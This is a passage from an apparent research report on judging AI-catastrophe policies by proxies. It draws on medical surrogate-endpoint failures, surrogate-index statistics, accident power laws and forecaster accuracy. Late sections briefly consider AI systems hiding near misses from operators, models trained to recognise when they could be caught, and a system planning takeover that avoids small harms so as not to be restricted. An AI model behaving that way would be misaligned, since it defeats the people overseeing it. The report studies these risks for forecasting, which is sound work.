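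HDL, often called good cholesterol, probably belongs in this group. *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis* (Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls, 2007) notes that people with more HDL have a lower risk of heart disease. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. The ILLUMINATE trial gave 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease either a statin or a statin with torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, had fallen by 25%.

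The torcetrapib trial was meant to last four and a half years, but NEJM Journal Watch reports that it ended after a median follow-up of 550 days because too many people taking the drug were dying. Their hazard ratio was 1.58 for death (95% interval 1.14–2.19) and 1.25 for heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

ILLUMINATE probably involved two separate failures. One is that raising HDL didn't slow the disease. Nissen and colleagues used ultrasound inside the coronary arteries of 1,188 patients to look for an effect on fatty deposits, and the cholesterol researcher Daniel Rader writes that the imaging trials found no such effect. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that artificially raising HDL in other trials hasn't consistently reduced heart disease.

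This can explain why torcetrapib failed to help, but not why it killed people. Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points. The investigators expected this to account for some of the deaths, but patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The drug also raised levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. Patients on torcetrapib whose potassium fell by more than the median were at higher risk of death, which is consistent with aldosterone contributing to the deaths, though nobody has established the cause. Anacetrapib, a later drug of the same class, raised HDL without the same harm. *Safety of anacetrapib in patients* (2010) gives a 94% probability that it doesn't increase heart attacks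 and similar events by 25%, the increase seen with torcetrapib. The deaths therefore seem specific to torcetrapib.

### One pathway among several

The FDA approved rosiglitazone for type 2 diabetes in 1999, and European regulators approved it in 2000, because short trials had shown that it lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months. People with diabetes often die of heart disease, so doctors hoped the drug would also prevent heart attacks. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) describes the RECORD trial, which followed 4,447 patients for six years. Adding rosiglitazone to standard drugs didn't reduce deaths from heart and circulatory disease or hospital admissions for it. More patients taking rosiglitazone went to hospital with heart failure, and they may have had more heart attacks. The drug was withdrawn from the European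 market in 2010.

Researchers disagree about how to classify this failure. Fleming and Powers call it an off-target effect, like the deaths in CAST. But high blood sugar is also only one cause of artery damage in diabetic patients. Fleming and Powers accept HbA1c as a valid surrogate for damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys, but not for heart attacks. Another trial, ACCORD, aimed for tighter control of blood sugar using whatever drugs were needed. This lowered HbA1c by about a percentage point more than standard treatment did, but more patients died.

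Drug reviewers in Canada seem to have drawn similar distinctions. *Surrogate outcomes*, a study of their decisions, found that they never questioned HbA1c as a surrogate when reviewing insulin for type 1 diabetes, but rejected it for two of three pills for type 2.

Whooping cough vaccines are a clearer example of a marker that captures only part of how a treatment works. A Swedish trial compared two vaccines with a placebo. One cut cases by 85% and the other by 58%, yet the less effective vaccine produced higher levels of two antibodies that researchers regarded as leading signs of protection. Fleming and Powers think the more effective vaccine probably worked better because it contained two additional ingredients, which provoked immune responses that those antibody tests didn't measure.

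A marker on the wrong pathway can also hide a benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, get repeated serious infections. In one trial, interferon cut these infections by 70%, although it had no detectable effect on how well the children's blood cells killed bacteria. The designers had considered using bacterial killing as the main measure to make the trial smaller and shorter, which would have led them to discard an effective drug.

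Even a marker on the right pathway can mislead if researchers measure it at the wrong time. Two drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack, reteplase and alteplase, work by restoring blood flow. An hour after treatment, 51% of patients on reteplase had normal flow, against 37% on alteplase. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% of those on reteplase and 7.22% of those on alteplase died within 30 days. Researchers then went back to the earlier data and found that alteplase had been ahead at 30 minutes, by 39% to 27%. The extra flow after an hour may have come too late to save heart muscle.

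### The surrogate paradox

CAST is an instance of the surrogate paradox, in which a drug improves the surrogate but harms patients. Side effects are one possible cause, but *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007), which named the paradox, showed that it can arise even with a surrogate that satisfies the published definitions of validity.

A hypothetical drug with no side effects shows how a surrogate can mislead. The drug affects survival only by changing heart rhythm, and three kinds of patient take it.

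| Share of patients | What the drug does to their heart rhythm | What a regular rhythm does for their survival |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Makes it regular | Nothing |
| 20% | Makes it irregular | Adds 50 percentage points |
| 40% | Nothing | Nothing |

The drug gives 40 of 100 patients a regular rhythm and takes it away from 20, so 20 more patients have one than before. A regular rhythm also helps patients on average. If all 100 had a regular rhythm, 10 more would survive than if all had an irregular one. But the drug causes 10 deaths, because it gives a regular rhythm only to patients whose survival doesn't depend on it and takes it away from patients whose survival does. A trial that reported only the average effect on rhythm would make the drug look beneficial.

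A treatment's average effect on a surrogate can be safely combined with the surrogate's average effect on the outcome only if the treatment changes the surrogate in the same people for whom the surrogate matters. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging a surrogate, and one is whether these are different people. MacCormick and colleagues list the other two, which concern the bypassing routes and the confounding described in the previous section. If the answer to all three is "probably not", a researcher can have more confidence in the surrogate, though MacCormick and colleagues describe the assessment as subjective.

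### Surrogates that held

LDL cholesterol and HDL cholesterol once looked equally promising as surrogates, since both predicted heart disease in observational studies and both had a plausible biological mechanism. Drug trials have since given stronger support to LDL. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2010), in *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol*, pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 patients and found about 22% fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events for each reduction of 1 millimole per litre in LDL. The benefit grew with the size of the LDL reduction, a relationship no one has shown for HDL.

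Even this evidence covers only drugs that work in a similar way. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by 25% in patients whose statin dose aimed to keep it below 2.59 millimoles per litre, a reduction of at most about 0.65. Based on the statin trials, we would expect up to 15% fewer events, but patients taking torcetrapib had 25% more. Fleming and Powers use torcetrapib as a warning against "bridging", which means validating a surrogate with one class of drugs and then relying on it for another.

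Blood pressure has the trial-level evidence as a surrogate that complete response in breast cancer lacked. In 2005 an FDA advisory committee considered randomised trials with a total of 500,000 patients, which covered five classes of drug separately because each might have its own side effects. Across these trials, drugs that lowered blood pressure more also prevented more heart attacks and strokes. Changes in blood pressure predicted effects on stroke very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly.

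Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, is even more directly linked to the outcome, because the virus causes AIDS. Ayupova and colleagues call reductions in viral load a reliable predictor of slower disease progression, and the Canadian reviewers accepted the measure in every HIV submission. Fleming and Powers are more cautious, ranking it as only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and only where the reduction is large and lasting. They rank the CD4 count lower still, as a mere correlate, although the disease destroys CD4 cells.

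The accepted surrogates therefore had a causal role in the disease that drugs could act on. Randomised trials had also measured the marker and the outcome together, for each type of drug and each outcome. Observational data alone, however large the sample, would have supported accepting HDL as a surrogate.

### How often anyone checks

Since 2018 the FDA has published a table of surrogates that companies may use to win approval, and updates it every six months. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (2022), by Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, all FDA staff, says the table covers more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group.

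In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), Joshua Wallach of Emory University and colleagues took 37 markers for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer and searched for pooled analyses of trials that compared a treatment's effect on the marker with its effect on patients. They found none for 22 of the markers. The other 15 had 54 analyses in total, with a median of 18.5 trials and about 90,000 patients per analysis. The analyses covered 109 pairings of a marker with an outcome. They reported a correlation for only 59 pairings, and for 10 of those, at least one analysis found a strong correlation, by roughly the German cut-off of R² = 0.72.

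A missing analysis doesn't show that a marker is invalid, and some diseases may be too rare or progress too slowly for enough trials to exist. The FDA also counts other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that agency officials once described pooled trials as the usual minimum for traditional approval, but more recently have cited a "range of sources", including evidence that the marker lies on the causal path of the disease, though HDL had a plausible causal path too. The federation adds that companies treat any marker in the table as accepted, whatever the evidence for it.

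The record in cancer is no better. Kemp and Prasad report that the FDA approved 83 cancer uses between 2009 and 2014, 55 of them on the basis of a surrogate, and that for 36 of the 55 nobody had published a trial-level validation. A review of existing validation studies covered 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival and found a strong link for 23% and a weak one for 52%. Only 5 of the review's 36 studies attempted a full search for relevant trials, and those five could extract data from only 352 of the 684 trials they found.

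Trials that use surrogates also tend to report larger benefits. Ciani and colleagues cite a comparison in which trials with a surrogate as their main measure overstated the benefit by more than 40%, relative to trials that measured a final outcome, meaning one that patients feel. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.46 (95% interval 1.05–2.04), so where a trial with a final outcome reported an odds ratio of 0.80, a similar surrogate trial would typically report about 0.55. The interval is wide, and the two sets of trials tested different treatments. Part of the gap may arise because a drug can change a laboratory measurement more easily than it can prevent a death. Whatever the cause, a health service that pays for drugs according to their apparent benefit will overpay.

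### Accelerated approval

The FDA has a formal procedure for relying on a surrogate that it hasn't validated. Accelerated approval, which began in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if it has an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must also run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if it fails, the company or the agency withdraws the drug. In Europe, a company must renew a conditional authorisation every year until it has produced the missing evidence.

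A provisional approval depends on a later trial to confirm the drug's benefit, and these trials have often come late. Pink Sheet's *PI3K Inhibitors* cites the FDA's target of completing confirmatory trials for cancer drugs within two to four years. Bevacizumab for breast cancer met this target. The FDA approved the drug in 2008 because it delayed progression by 5.9 months. Later trials showed much more toxicity and no gain in survival or quality of life, and the approval ended in 2011.

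The provisional approvals of PI3K inhibitors lasted longer. Idelalisib's approval for lymphoma began in 2014 and ended in 2022 because the company could not recruit enough patients to complete the required trial. Copanlisib's lasted from 2017 to 2024. The FDA had granted it after a trial without a comparison group, in which 59% of patients responded, according to *Management of Gastro-Intestinal Toxicity of the Pi3 Kinase Inhibitor*. In the confirmatory trial, patients who took copanlisib with standard treatment went 32.9 months without progression, compared with 33.3 months for patients on standard treatment alone. The confirmatory trial of duvelisib for lymphoma never took place.

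Trials without a comparison group are common in accelerated approval, and they made it hard to attribute deaths to PI3K inhibitors. When a lymphoma patient dies of pneumonia, such a trial can't show whether the drug or the disease was responsible. Targeted Oncology's *FDA's ODAC Votes for Requiring Randomized Data* reports that in April 2022 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future PI3K inhibitors should need randomised evidence. By January 2025, according to Hao and colleagues, companies had given up every US approval of these drugs for lymphoma.

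Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed that 20 of the 46 helped patients live longer or better. The FDA still converted 29 to regular approval, while companies withdrew ten and seven remained undecided. The gap arises because the FDA also accepts surrogates as confirmation. Of 48 conversions up to 2023, 19 rested on longer survival and 21 on delayed progression, which is itself a surrogate. One followed a failed confirmatory trial.

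Ian Liu and colleagues extended the work beyond cancer in 2025. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that they examined 50 products approved for 26 diseases between 2013 and 2024 and checked whether the trials behind each decision had measured a surrogate or a clinical outcome. Eleven of the products were drugs for neurological diseases, and 12 were vaccines. Vaccines usually win such approvals based on antibody levels, the type of marker that ranked the two whooping cough vaccines in the wrong order. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes continuing worry about how heavily the agency depends on surrogates.

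Once a drug has regular approval, the company has no further duty to show that it works. Kemp and Prasad describe a follow-up of 36 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on surrogates. After a median of 4.4 years, five had lengthened lives in a randomised trial, 18 had failed to, and the effect of the other 13 on survival was unknown. Of the 18 that failed, one improved patients' quality of life, and the FDA had withdrawn only one.

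Trials that rely on surrogates are also short and small, so rare side effects appear only after approval, when doctors have to weigh them against a benefit that nobody has measured. Fleming and Powers give the example of natalizumab, which the FDA approved because it reduced relapses in multiple sclerosis. Some patients then developed an often fatal brain infection. To judge whether the drug was worth that risk, doctors needed to know whether it kept patients out of wheelchairs, and the trials were too short to show that.

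### What the speed is worth

Accelerated approval has defenders because some early approvals were for drugs that proved effective. The FDA approved imatinib for chronic myelogenous leukaemia based on blood counts and tests of patients' chromosomes (*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, 2026). The drug turned a cancer that usually killed within years into one that most patients can live with. HIV patients in the 1990s could not have waited for trials to show that each new drug combination reduced deaths. The FDA gave lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, accelerated approval in 2023 because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, and granted regular approval after the confirmatory data arrived.

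The 20 successes that Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff counted reached patients earlier than they otherwise would have, but patients also took 26 treatments without proof of benefit, some of them toxic. That may be worthwhile for someone with months to live and no other treatment. Kemp and Prasad accept unvalidated surrogates for rare and dire conditions with few alternatives, provided the company has already recruited all the patients for the confirmatory trial. A 2022 law came closer to this condition by letting the FDA require that the trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

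They doubt that surrogates save as much time as companies say. A trial of T-DM1, a breast cancer drug, took about three and a half years to show longer survival in patients whose cancer had already resisted one treatment. A trial of pertuzumab in newly treated patients measured delayed progression instead and took nearly as long, 40 months. The surrogate had let the company begin with healthier patients, who are more numerous and take longer to get worse, so the company mostly gained a larger market.

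Outcome trials can also be quick when a drug does serious harm. CAST needed only 1,498 patients, followed for an average of ten months, to show that a treatment doctors were giving to hundreds of thousands of patients was harmful. Surrogates save the most time when the final outcome is decades away, but mistakes also take longest to discover in those cases.

### Failure mechanisms to check in a forecasting question

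The drug cases suggest questions to ask before judging an AI policy by its effect on a proxy. Someone who only wants to update a probability can skip the second question, because an association is enough for that.

1. Could the policy raise the risk by a route that the proxy doesn't register? Encainide suppressed extra heartbeats and killed patients. A licensing rule might reduce AI accidents while concentrating the most powerful systems in one company.
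2. Do the proxy and the catastrophe share a cause that the policy leaves alone? Raising a mother's CD4 count doesn't remove the virus. A filter that blocks deceptive answers from an AI model doesn't change whatever in its training made it deceptive.
3. Are there other routes to the catastrophe, or to safety? The better whooping cough vaccine lost on two antibodies, and interferon worked without changing the marker. A policy against AI-designed pathogens may do nothing about AI systems that seize control, and a policy that works may leave the proxy where it was.
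4. Does the policy change the proxy where the proxy matters? The invented heart drug helped only patients whose rhythm was harmless. A safety standard might cut incidents at careful companies and have no effect on reckless ones.
5. Does the question resolve at the right time, and is the change large and lasting enough? The faster clot-dissolving drug at one hour was the slower one at 30 minutes. Patients on duvelisib seemed to be doing well for more than three years.
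6. Does the evidence for the link come from a different kind of system or policy? LDL cholesterol predicted the benefits of statins and failed with torcetrapib. A link that holds for chatbots may not hold for AI agents that run for weeks without supervision.

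## Validating a proxy when the final outcome has never been observed

Researchers discovered by counting deaths that encainide was killing patients, and every method of validating a surrogate relies on similar counts of the final outcome. Human extinction has no past cases, and there is only one world to observe. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, researchers will have the equivalent of a trial with one patient, who survived. A catastrophe that left survivors would add a single case, and nobody would know how the same world would have fared under a different policy.

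Economists and online businesses have a milder form of this problem. They want to know how a school reform will affect adult earnings, or how a redesigned website will affect next year's sales, and they have to decide before those results arrive. But they have records of earlier pupils who grew up and earlier customers who stayed or left, and they can use these records to estimate the results.

### The surrogate index

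Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many short-run measures into one prediction of a long-run effect. Suppose researchers randomly assign pupils to small or ordinary classes because they want to know whether small classes increase graduation from high school. So far they have only maths and reading scores. They also need older records that show both the scores and the graduation of other pupils. From these they estimate how graduation depends on the two scores, and the resulting formula is the surrogate index. They apply it to each pupil in the trial and compare the average prediction for small classes with the average for ordinary ones. If the formula is a weighted sum, this comes to

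predicted effect on graduation = (effect on maths × weight of maths) + (effect on reading × weight of reading)

If small classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and in the old records each maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher and each reading point with a rate 1 percentage point higher, the predicted effect is a 4 percentage point rise in the graduation rate.

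The prediction is right if three assumptions hold. First, treatment in the trial must be as good as random, which randomisation guarantees. Second, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the short-run measures. This assumption, called surrogacy, is Prentice's central criterion applied to a set of measures instead of one. It fails if small classes improve behaviour in ways that help pupils graduate but don't affect test scores. Third, the old records must be comparable to the trial, which means that the link between the measures and the outcome is the same in both and that the records include pupils with scores like those in the trial.

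Using many measures makes surrogacy more believable. Clicks on an advertisement may predict purchases, but a misleading advertisement can raise clicks without selling anything. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. Still, Athey and colleagues prove that if nobody observes the treatment and the final outcome in the same people, no data can contradict the three assumptions taken together. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) offers a version of the method for cases where an unmeasured factor, such as a pupil's home life, affects both the scores and graduation.

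### Checks against long-run experiments

Researchers can test the index by hiding long-run results they already have. Athey and colleagues did this with GAIN, a Californian job programme of the 1980s that offered places to welfare recipients at random. They hid the later results from Riverside county and used data from three other counties as the old records, after removing the information on who had joined the programme. The programme actually raised average employment in Riverside over nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

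| Quarters of data used | Prediction of the surrogate index | Average effect up to then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

The programme's early effect was large and then faded, so assuming it would last would have given a badly wrong estimate. The index came close to the actual long-term effect with only a year and a half of data.

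Six quarters of GAIN data passed a test of surrogacy but failed a test of comparability. People in Riverside worked about one percentage point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record. The predicted effect was still accurate because subtracting the control group from the treated group removes a gap that both groups share. If researchers don't assume comparability, the data are consistent with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 percentage points. If they drop surrogacy instead, the range is −18.6 to +12.4, so the precision of the estimate comes mostly from the assumptions.

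GAIN was also a favourable case because the early measures included employment itself, so the index already contained six of the 36 quarters that made up the final outcome. For extinction, no part of the outcome can be observed early.

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) reports a broader check on nine trials, lasting 5 to 20 years, of cash grants, deworming, psychotherapy and similar programmes in poorer countries. The index underestimated the benefits by 0.05 standard deviations on average, a quarter of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. Bernard and colleagues suspect that the short-run surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. They found no sign that the bias was smaller when the formula predicted individuals' outcomes more accurately, which is similar to the gap between individual-level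 and trial-level association in breast cancer.

One suggestion is to read the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. The research organisation Rethink Priorities analysed eight of the trials and found that errors grew only slowly with the forecasting horizon but varied around their average with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the errors follow a bell curve, more than a third of the predictions were too high, so the index is a lower bound only on average.

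Companies have the most experience with such predictions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from 200 Netflix experiments to predict effects after 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day results about 95% of the time. Most experiments have no clear effect, though, and agreement on those is easy. The predictions identified at most 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), once the first month had passed, predictions of a treatment's effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from the real effect.

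*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed at a workshop that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs, but there are exceptions. Facebook once removed some of the terms that penalise clickbait and other poor content from its ranking formula for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

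The specialists found that the short-run version of the long-run measure is usually hard to improve on as a proxy. It does badly when the outcome is a rare, one-time event and when a company launches something radically new, and both conditions would apply to AI catastrophe. Platforms also stop obviously bad changes early, so they have little evidence on how well surrogates work for harmful changes. The specialists agreed that nobody can validate a surrogate index without running at least some long-term experiments.

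### Many noisy proxies

Even when a valid surrogate exists, researchers may be unable to see it. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, consider a company that cares about customers' satisfaction but observes only clicks, page views and the like. Each of these proxies is satisfaction plus some noise. If the noise in each proxy is independent, an index built from k proxies recovers this share of the true long-run effect:

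share recovered = k × V / (k × V + N)

V is the variance of satisfaction among customers and N is the variance of the noise in one proxy. The share approaches 100% as the number of proxies, k, grows, so a company with hundreds of poor proxies can do nearly as well as one with a perfect measure.

If the proxies have some noise in common, with variance B, and each also has separate noise with variance E, the share becomes V / (V + B + E/k), which can never exceed V / (V + B). The table assumes that each proxy contains as much noise as signal.

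| Number of proxies | All noise independent | Half the noise in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 63% |
| 20 | 95% | 66% |
| 100 | 99% | 66% |

AI benchmarks probably belong in the right-hand column. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that test questions from widely used benchmarks have leaked into AI models' training data, which inflates many scores at once.

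Lal and colleagues also find that the bias persists as the number of hidden causes grows if each has only a few proxies. Adding proxies for a cause that researchers already measure well doesn't help. Whether AI causes a catastrophe may depend on how capable the systems are, what goals they have, how well companies guard them and how governments react. Adding capability benchmarks would improve measurement of only the first of these.

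### Which assumption fails for AI

Like every version of the surrogate index, the many-proxies method starts from records that contain the long-run outcome. Suppose researchers applied it to extinction, listing AI accidents, spending on computing and other relevant measures for every year since 1950, along with whether humanity died out that year. Extinction did not occur in any of those years, so the best-fitting formula would give every measure a weight of zero. It would therefore predict that no AI policy affects extinction, whether the policy bans dangerous systems or subsidises them.

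The comparability assumption fails here. The records can't show how the measures relate to extinction in a world with far more capable AI, because none of them describes such a world. The bounds that Athey and colleagues calculate for this situation don't help either, because they also start from the index.

Surrogacy is also doubtful. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI systems take over much of a company's internal AI research and become enormously more capable before the company releases anything. Public measures would miss that route entirely.

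### Testing the chain link by link

Researchers could instead divide the path to catastrophe into steps and study the ones that happen often enough to measure. A model might behave dangerously in a test, then do so after its release, then cause harm that its developer can't stop, and finally cause a catastrophe. With records from several hundred models, researchers could measure how well behaviour in tests predicts behaviour after release.

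The approach works best if AI advances gradually. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Researchers could then check most of the links before the last one mattered. Testing links can also correct firm beliefs. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, but thought the tools had made them 20% faster. Good benchmark scores had not guaranteed faster work, though the tools have improved greatly since.

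This approach is limited because most of the uncertainty is in the links nobody can test. Suppose researchers establish that there is a 40% chance that some leading model behaves dangerously in tests, and a 25% chance that such a model then causes a serious incident, so the chance of both is 10%. If informed people's estimates of the chance that a serious incident leads to catastrophe range from 0.1% to 30%, the chance of catastrophe by this route is between 0.01% and 3%. The upper figure is 300 times the lower one, and knowing the first two probabilities exactly would not narrow that gap.

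Success at each observable link does not guarantee a good final outcome, as the trials of PI3K inhibitors showed. An AI company might find a training method that reduces dangerous behaviour in tests and also reduces incidents after release. If the method worked by making models better at recognising when they could be caught, it would pass both checks while making the next step towards catastrophe more likely.

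Outsiders may also be unable to observe some links. According to Sarma and colleagues, the best evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research is in AI companies' private records.

### Borrowing from other technologies

Nuclear reactors have melted down and aircraft have crashed, so researchers could check whether near misses predicted those disasters, and whether countries that reduced near misses also reduced disasters. The second check would measure a trial-level association, with countries in place of trials. Athey and colleagues recommend a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-run results in several studies. If an early sign, such as companies hiding near misses, had preceded disasters in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry, it would be reasonable to watch for it in AI.

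Comparability is again the difficulty, because the link between a proxy and the final outcome may not carry over from one technology to another, just as it did not from statins to torcetrapib. Comparability failed when tested even among California counties that ran versions of the same programme. The platform specialists warn that an index learned from experiments on notifications can badly mislead a company about changes to how it ranks posts, and that old indices go out of date.

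AI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that affect the link between a proxy and the final outcome. Electricity took decades to change the economy, which left time to learn from accidents, but Sarma and colleagues report the argument that very capable AI could remove the obstacles to its own spread. An AI system might also conceal a near miss from its operators, which a reactor can't do.

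The reactions of governments and companies also distort the borrowed records. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a similar problem in business data. When companies' further investments in some customers raise sales, the index counts the increase as an effect of the customers' early behaviour, so it overestimates the effect of any new treatment that changes early behaviour. With dangerous technologies, the error could go the other way. If near misses led to inspections and stricter rules, the records would show few disasters after near misses, and a researcher might conclude that near misses are harmless.

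The fact that none of the technologies in such a library has caused extinction is only weak evidence about AI. If 20 past technologies had each carried a 3% risk of extinction, the XPT experts' figure for AI, humanity would have had a 54% chance of surviving them all. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the chance would have been 93%. Survival is therefore 1.7 times as likely under the lower figure. Even that ratio may overstate the evidence, because anyone who makes this calculation is bound to find that humanity has survived.

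### Extrapolating from smaller harms

Seismologists estimate how often large earthquakes happen partly from the far more numerous small ones. Somebody could try the same with AI accidents, using a power law. Among accidents that kill at least 100 people, the share that kill at least x is

(x / 100)^(−α)

where α is the tail exponent. If α is 1, accidents with a hundred times as many deaths are a hundred times rarer. If α is 0.5, they are only ten times rarer. A toll of 100 million is a million times the starting point of 100, so a small change in α makes a very large difference.

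| Tail exponent α | Chance that an accident killing at least 100 people kills at least 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 250 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The usual estimate of α from n accidents has a standard error of about α/√n. With 100 accidents and an estimate of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the chance of the worst outcome is uncertain by a factor of 16. With 25 accidents, the factor is about 250, and nobody has a record of 25 AI accidents on this scale.

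The superforecasters and experts in the XPT could restate their disagreement in these terms. Suppose there will be 50 independent AI accidents by 2100 that each kill at least 100 people, and that a catastrophe means 800 million deaths, about 10% of humanity. The superforecasters' 2.13% chance of catastrophe then corresponds to an exponent α of 0.49, and the experts' 12% to an α of 0.38. Telling these exponents apart with reasonable confidence would take about 60 such accidents, more than the 50 assumed here.

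Researchers could get more data by starting from accidents that kill one person. A thousand of those would narrow the uncertainty about 100 million deaths to a factor of about three. But the estimate would be valid only if collisions with driverless cars follow the same law as the collapse of a civilisation. The law may also change at larger scales, since an explosion can't kill more people than live nearby, while an engineered virus can keep spreading. Sarma and colleagues point out more generally that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict breaks in a trend.

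The curve is also an unreliable guide to policy. Fifty accidents with an α of 0.5 imply about a 5% chance of one that kills 100 million. A rule that halved the number of accidents would halve that risk if α stayed the same. But if the rule mostly prevented small accidents, large ones would make up a bigger share of the rest. If α fell to 0.45 as a result, the risk would still be about 5%, even though the regulator would see half as many accidents.

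An AI takeover might not lie on the accident curve. An accident happens when a system fails at what it is trying to do, but a takeover requires it to succeed. A system planning a takeover would also have reason to avoid small harms, since they would lead people to restrict it. Suppose α is 1, so that 50 accidents imply a 0.005% chance of 100 million deaths, and the chance of a takeover is 1%. Almost all the risk would then come from takeover, which the accident record doesn't measure. A low accident count would be weak evidence for or against a takeover.

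### What would raise the grade of the evidence

Proxies for AI catastrophe remain at the bottom of medicine's ranking of evidence, but parts of the chain could rise. To reach the middle grade, researchers would need to record test results before each model's release and incidents afterwards, using the same definitions for every company. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that outside bodies keep secret from developers and standard measures of how much AI research AI systems are doing, both of which would help.

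The top grade requires experiments. A company could give a safeguard to a random half of its users, measure the effect on both test results and incidents, and repeat this for dozens of safeguards. Sigerson and colleagues warn that if each safeguard has a small effect, chance differences between the groups will move both measures together and create a false link. Researchers can detect this by shuffling the records of who received the safeguard, which removes any true effect, and checking whether the link remains. They can avoid it by using half of the users in each experiment to estimate the effect on tests and the other half to estimate the effect on incidents.

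Such experiments could justify the top grade for the link between tests and incidents. The link between survivable incidents and a catastrophe that kills most people would still rest on plausibility, although each larger incident would reduce the extrapolation needed.

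## Whether near-term accuracy shows whose long-run forecast to trust

Near-term questions might show whose forecasts of an AI catastrophe to trust, even if no near-term event can stand in for one. Nobody can score the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 or the superforecasters' 0.38%. But both groups made forecasts about the 2020s, and if one group did clearly better on those, its view of 2100 might deserve more weight.

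Using near-term accuracy to decide whose long-run forecast to trust assumes three things. Skill at forecasting the next few years has to extend to forecasts decades ahead. It also has to carry over to events that are rare or have never happened. And the near-term questions have to distinguish between people who disagree about the long run, which is possible only if those people answer them differently.

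### How the XPT participants did

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile among the participants.

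Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

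These results make it hard to use the scores to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have scored at least as well as a typical participant, but would also have put the chance of human extinction at zero over any period.

The groups did differ on AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
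|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios of the probabilities the two groups gave them would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably reflect AI in general improving faster than people expected, so the evidence favours the experts by closer to what any one outcome gives, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

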